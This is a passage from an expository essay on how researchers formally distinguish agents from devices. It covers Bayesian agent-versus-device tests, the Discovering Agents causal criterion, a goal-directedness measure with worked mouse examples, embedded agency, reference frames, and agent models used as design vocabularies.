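*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns that comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs, and at first considers it equally likely to be a device or an agent. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, but errs at some rate. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals. The observer works out how probable the observed actions are under each hypothesis, then uses Bayes' rule to update the two probabilities.

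Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The odds below follow from the reported likelihoods:

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | About 300 million to 1 |
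| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals can change | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path, if goals can't change | Device | About a trillion to 1 |

The last two rows matter for Fulbright's model because an observer who assumed that goals stay fixed would regard an agent with a working *alter* function as a device.

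The result also depends on which rules and goals the observer considers, and how probable each is at the start. If the observer considers every computable device and ignores computing time, one of those devices is a program that contains a planner and a goal, so the device hypothesis can never fall behind by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect.

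### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent trying to stop the water. And if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it.

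"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock wouldn't adapt in this way. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, that probability would fall to 0.3, so a mouse that knew about the change should try to go left. If it does, it meets the definition, because it changed its policy when the effects of its actions changed.

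The same method can separate ends from means. If someone arranges for the mouse to get cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese.

This distinguishes the two robots with three-unit batteries, which behaved identically on an ordinary day. Suppose a cable powers their deliveries, so that battery charge no longer affects the deliveries. The robot with the fixed utility function stops recharging, but the one that follows the battery rule still goes to recharge whenever its charge is low. If that robot picks actions by their predicted effect on the battery, it will also adapt when someone changes which action charges it, so charge has become an end for it.

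Applied strictly, the test excludes many systems that people call agents. A thermostat fails because it would still switch the device on when the room is cold, even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. A policy that no longer learns also fails, however well it performs. Kenton and colleagues say the agent is the thermostat together with its designers, or the policy together with its training process, because those larger systems would have adapted. The delivery robot could pass by itself if its *learn* function detected that someone had swapped the wires to its motors. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

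An experimenter must be able to change how the world works and make the system aware of the change, which is easy in a simulation and often impossible elsewhere. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter records. If a utility variable is missing from the model, its causes appear to be utility variables instead. Someone who recorded the fixed-utility robot's charge but not its deliveries would conclude that it wanted charge for its own sake.

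### Measuring goal-directedness

Both tests so far sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how far a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour. Their example also uses a mouse, but without ice. The mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

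The calculation needs a prediction of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but an imperfect one may still be seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies have the form

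P(*a*) = exp(β E[*U* | *a*]) ÷ Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> exp(β E[*U* | *a*′])

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the better action.

The next step is to find the β that predicts the actual mouse best. With β = ln 2, the formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for going towards the cheese, which matches exactly. The average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does is

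0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well with a negative β.

When the goal is unknown, one can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. If the utility can depend on the system's own actions, the 1-or-0 function gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment. A utility of zero everywhere is also harmless, because although it is consistent with anything the mouse might do, it predicts only random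 choices and therefore scores 0.

One test of the measure used a 4 × 10 grid where the agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The agent's score fell towards zero as it chose at random more often. The best policy's score for the official goal also fell as the target area grew from one square to as many as four, since reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. Its score with the goal left unspecified stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

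Suppose the light switch decides whether to transmit current, and its utility is +1 if people get what they asked for and −1 if they don't. Its behaviour fits this utility perfectly, so it scores 0.69 per flick on this measure, the same as the perfect mouse. The measure compares a goal only with random choice and not with a simpler mechanical description, which was Shoham's point. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the switch, because the switch would work as before if someone rewired the lamp so that current turned the lamp off.

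MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. The calculation may be infeasible for large problems, and it requires running other policies in the same environment. The score also reflects behaviour only in the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. A low score may only mean that the researcher didn't think of the right variable.

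### The boundary between agent and environment

All these tests need someone to decide first which system to examine and what counts as its output. Orseau and colleagues state that this is a simplification. Fulbright's tuple has a built-in boundary that only percepts can cross into the agent and only actions can cross out of it, so nothing in *S* can damage *K* or switch off *learn*. In the model, the robot's *action* function keeps returning moves after the battery is flat, although in a real robot the computer that calculates them would have no power.

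Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), argue that this picture fits a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, can be far more complex than the game, and can't be harmed by anything in it. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, which causes several problems.

One omission is the limit that memory size places on what an agent can represent. Suppose the robot's controller has 1,000 bits of memory, so it can be in 2<sup>1000</sup> states. A complete description of the corridor, including the controller, would have 1,386 times as many states, so the controller can't hold a different internal model for each of them, even with perfect sensors.

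Another omission concerns how an agent chooses. To compare its actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But a robot that knows its own program may be able to prove that it will turn left. In ordinary logic, "if I go right, I will be stranded" is then true because the robot won't go right, and so is "if I go right, the parcel will arrive at once". Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the worse of two options because it has proved that the better one would turn out badly, a proof that is valid only because the agent never takes the better option.

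Some models open the boundary between agent and environment in one place. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent replace its own percepts, and in the model by Everitt and colleagues an action can replace the agent's utility function. Removing the boundary completely would require including all the agent's stores in the environment state. Changes to beliefs and goals would then be changes in the world, covered by *do*, and *model*, *learn*, *alter* and *assess* would no longer be separate functions.

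Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, similarly begin by describing a world with one rule for how its state changes, then divide that rule into the agent's contribution and that of everything else. They define an autonomous agent as part of its environment and require its actions to affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies, but a payroll program that runs once and stops doesn't. Fulbright's signatures have no such requirement, since *do* could return the same next state for every action. But Franklin and Graesser still need someone to specify which contribution is the agent's.

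### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues start from a common definition in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make first, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. They call these four choices a reference frame.

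So far, the delivery robot's battery has been part of the environment, but someone repairing the robot might draw the boundary around the casing, which would make the charge part of the agent. Whether the robot is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables an observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues also point out. Whether a system has a goal or adapts also depends on how it is described. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be described as having exactly that goal. A robot controlled by a fixed table with 96 rows adapts in the sense that its action changes when the percept changes, but not in the sense of changing the table itself.

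Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames are much more useful than others, and they mention predictive power as one way to choose. Once an observer has settled on a frame, the rest is a matter of fact, such as whether a robot with a low battery heads for position 10 after someone moves the dock there.

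*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) similarly treats goals and beliefs as things an observer attributes to a system. If the system is a robot, the observer may be its designer, and the goal is part of the specification. Another observer could attribute different goals to the same robot. If the robot is built with Fulbright's stores, an engineer can also read the contents of *G*, but these may not match the robot's behaviour, as when it overestimated its battery use and stopped delivering.

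### A recent model with separate stores

Bang Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, propose a framework for agents built around large language models and similar systems. Like Fulbright's tuple, it keeps separate stores. The agent's mental state has parts for memory, a world model, emotions, goals and reward. At each time step, the agent perceives its environment, a learning function updates the mental state, and a reasoning function uses the updated state to choose an action.

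This closes some of the gaps. The stores have time indices, so the order of updates is clear. The learning function takes the previous action as input as well as the new observation. Perception depends on the mental state, so an agent's goals can affect what it notices, whereas Fulbright's *see* depends only on the environment.

The general framework does not fill the larger gaps. Goals and reward are separate parts of the mental state, and the framework has no rule for deriving one from the other. The reasoning function can be any function from mental states to actions, including one that always returns "wait". A single learning function replaces *learn*, *alter* and *assess*, so the framework specifies even less about when a goal should change. The mental state is also still separate from the environment, so Demski and Garrabrant's problems remain.

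### Vocabularies for comparing designs

These criticisms matter less if such models are vocabularies rather than theories. Fulbright hopes that his later Model of Expertise, which reuses the tuple's stores, will provide a "common language" for comparing systems and designs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also describes its purpose as making a "structural vocabulary" explicit. It has separate states for the world, the agent's understanding of the user, and the agent's own condition, partly so that limits set by the user don't disappear into a reward function. If the mail room forbids deliveries after six o'clock, an engineer can check a separate entry for that rule more easily than a penalty mixed in with everything else the robot values.

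*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) defends a similar view of agent models in general. Slime mould, a single-celled organism, can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it with target levels and feedback alone. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, since it has no memory system or representation of its goal. A developmental biologist would see goal-directed behaviour spread across its parts. Hallgren argues that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, because each predicts some things well. But their predictions differ, so an experiment could count against any of them. For example, the cognitive scientist expects no learning from one maze to the next, while the biologist expects the organism to adapt to new disturbances.

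Fulbright's tuple makes no predictions of this kind, so it would be empty as a theory, but it is a useful vocabulary for stating quickly and accurately how two designs differ. In its terms, ARTUE has an *alter* function that forms new goals from explanations. In McKenney and Ruml's planner, *alter* and *assess* return their inputs unchanged, and all its processing is in *model* and *action*.

A vocabulary still has to use each word in one sense. Two designers could both fill in *U*, one with weights on goals and the other with utilities of whole runs, and wrongly believe that they had built the same kind of agent. The Tileworld ratio shows the difference, since it is a valid utility over runs but no fixed assignment of points to filled holes can reproduce it.
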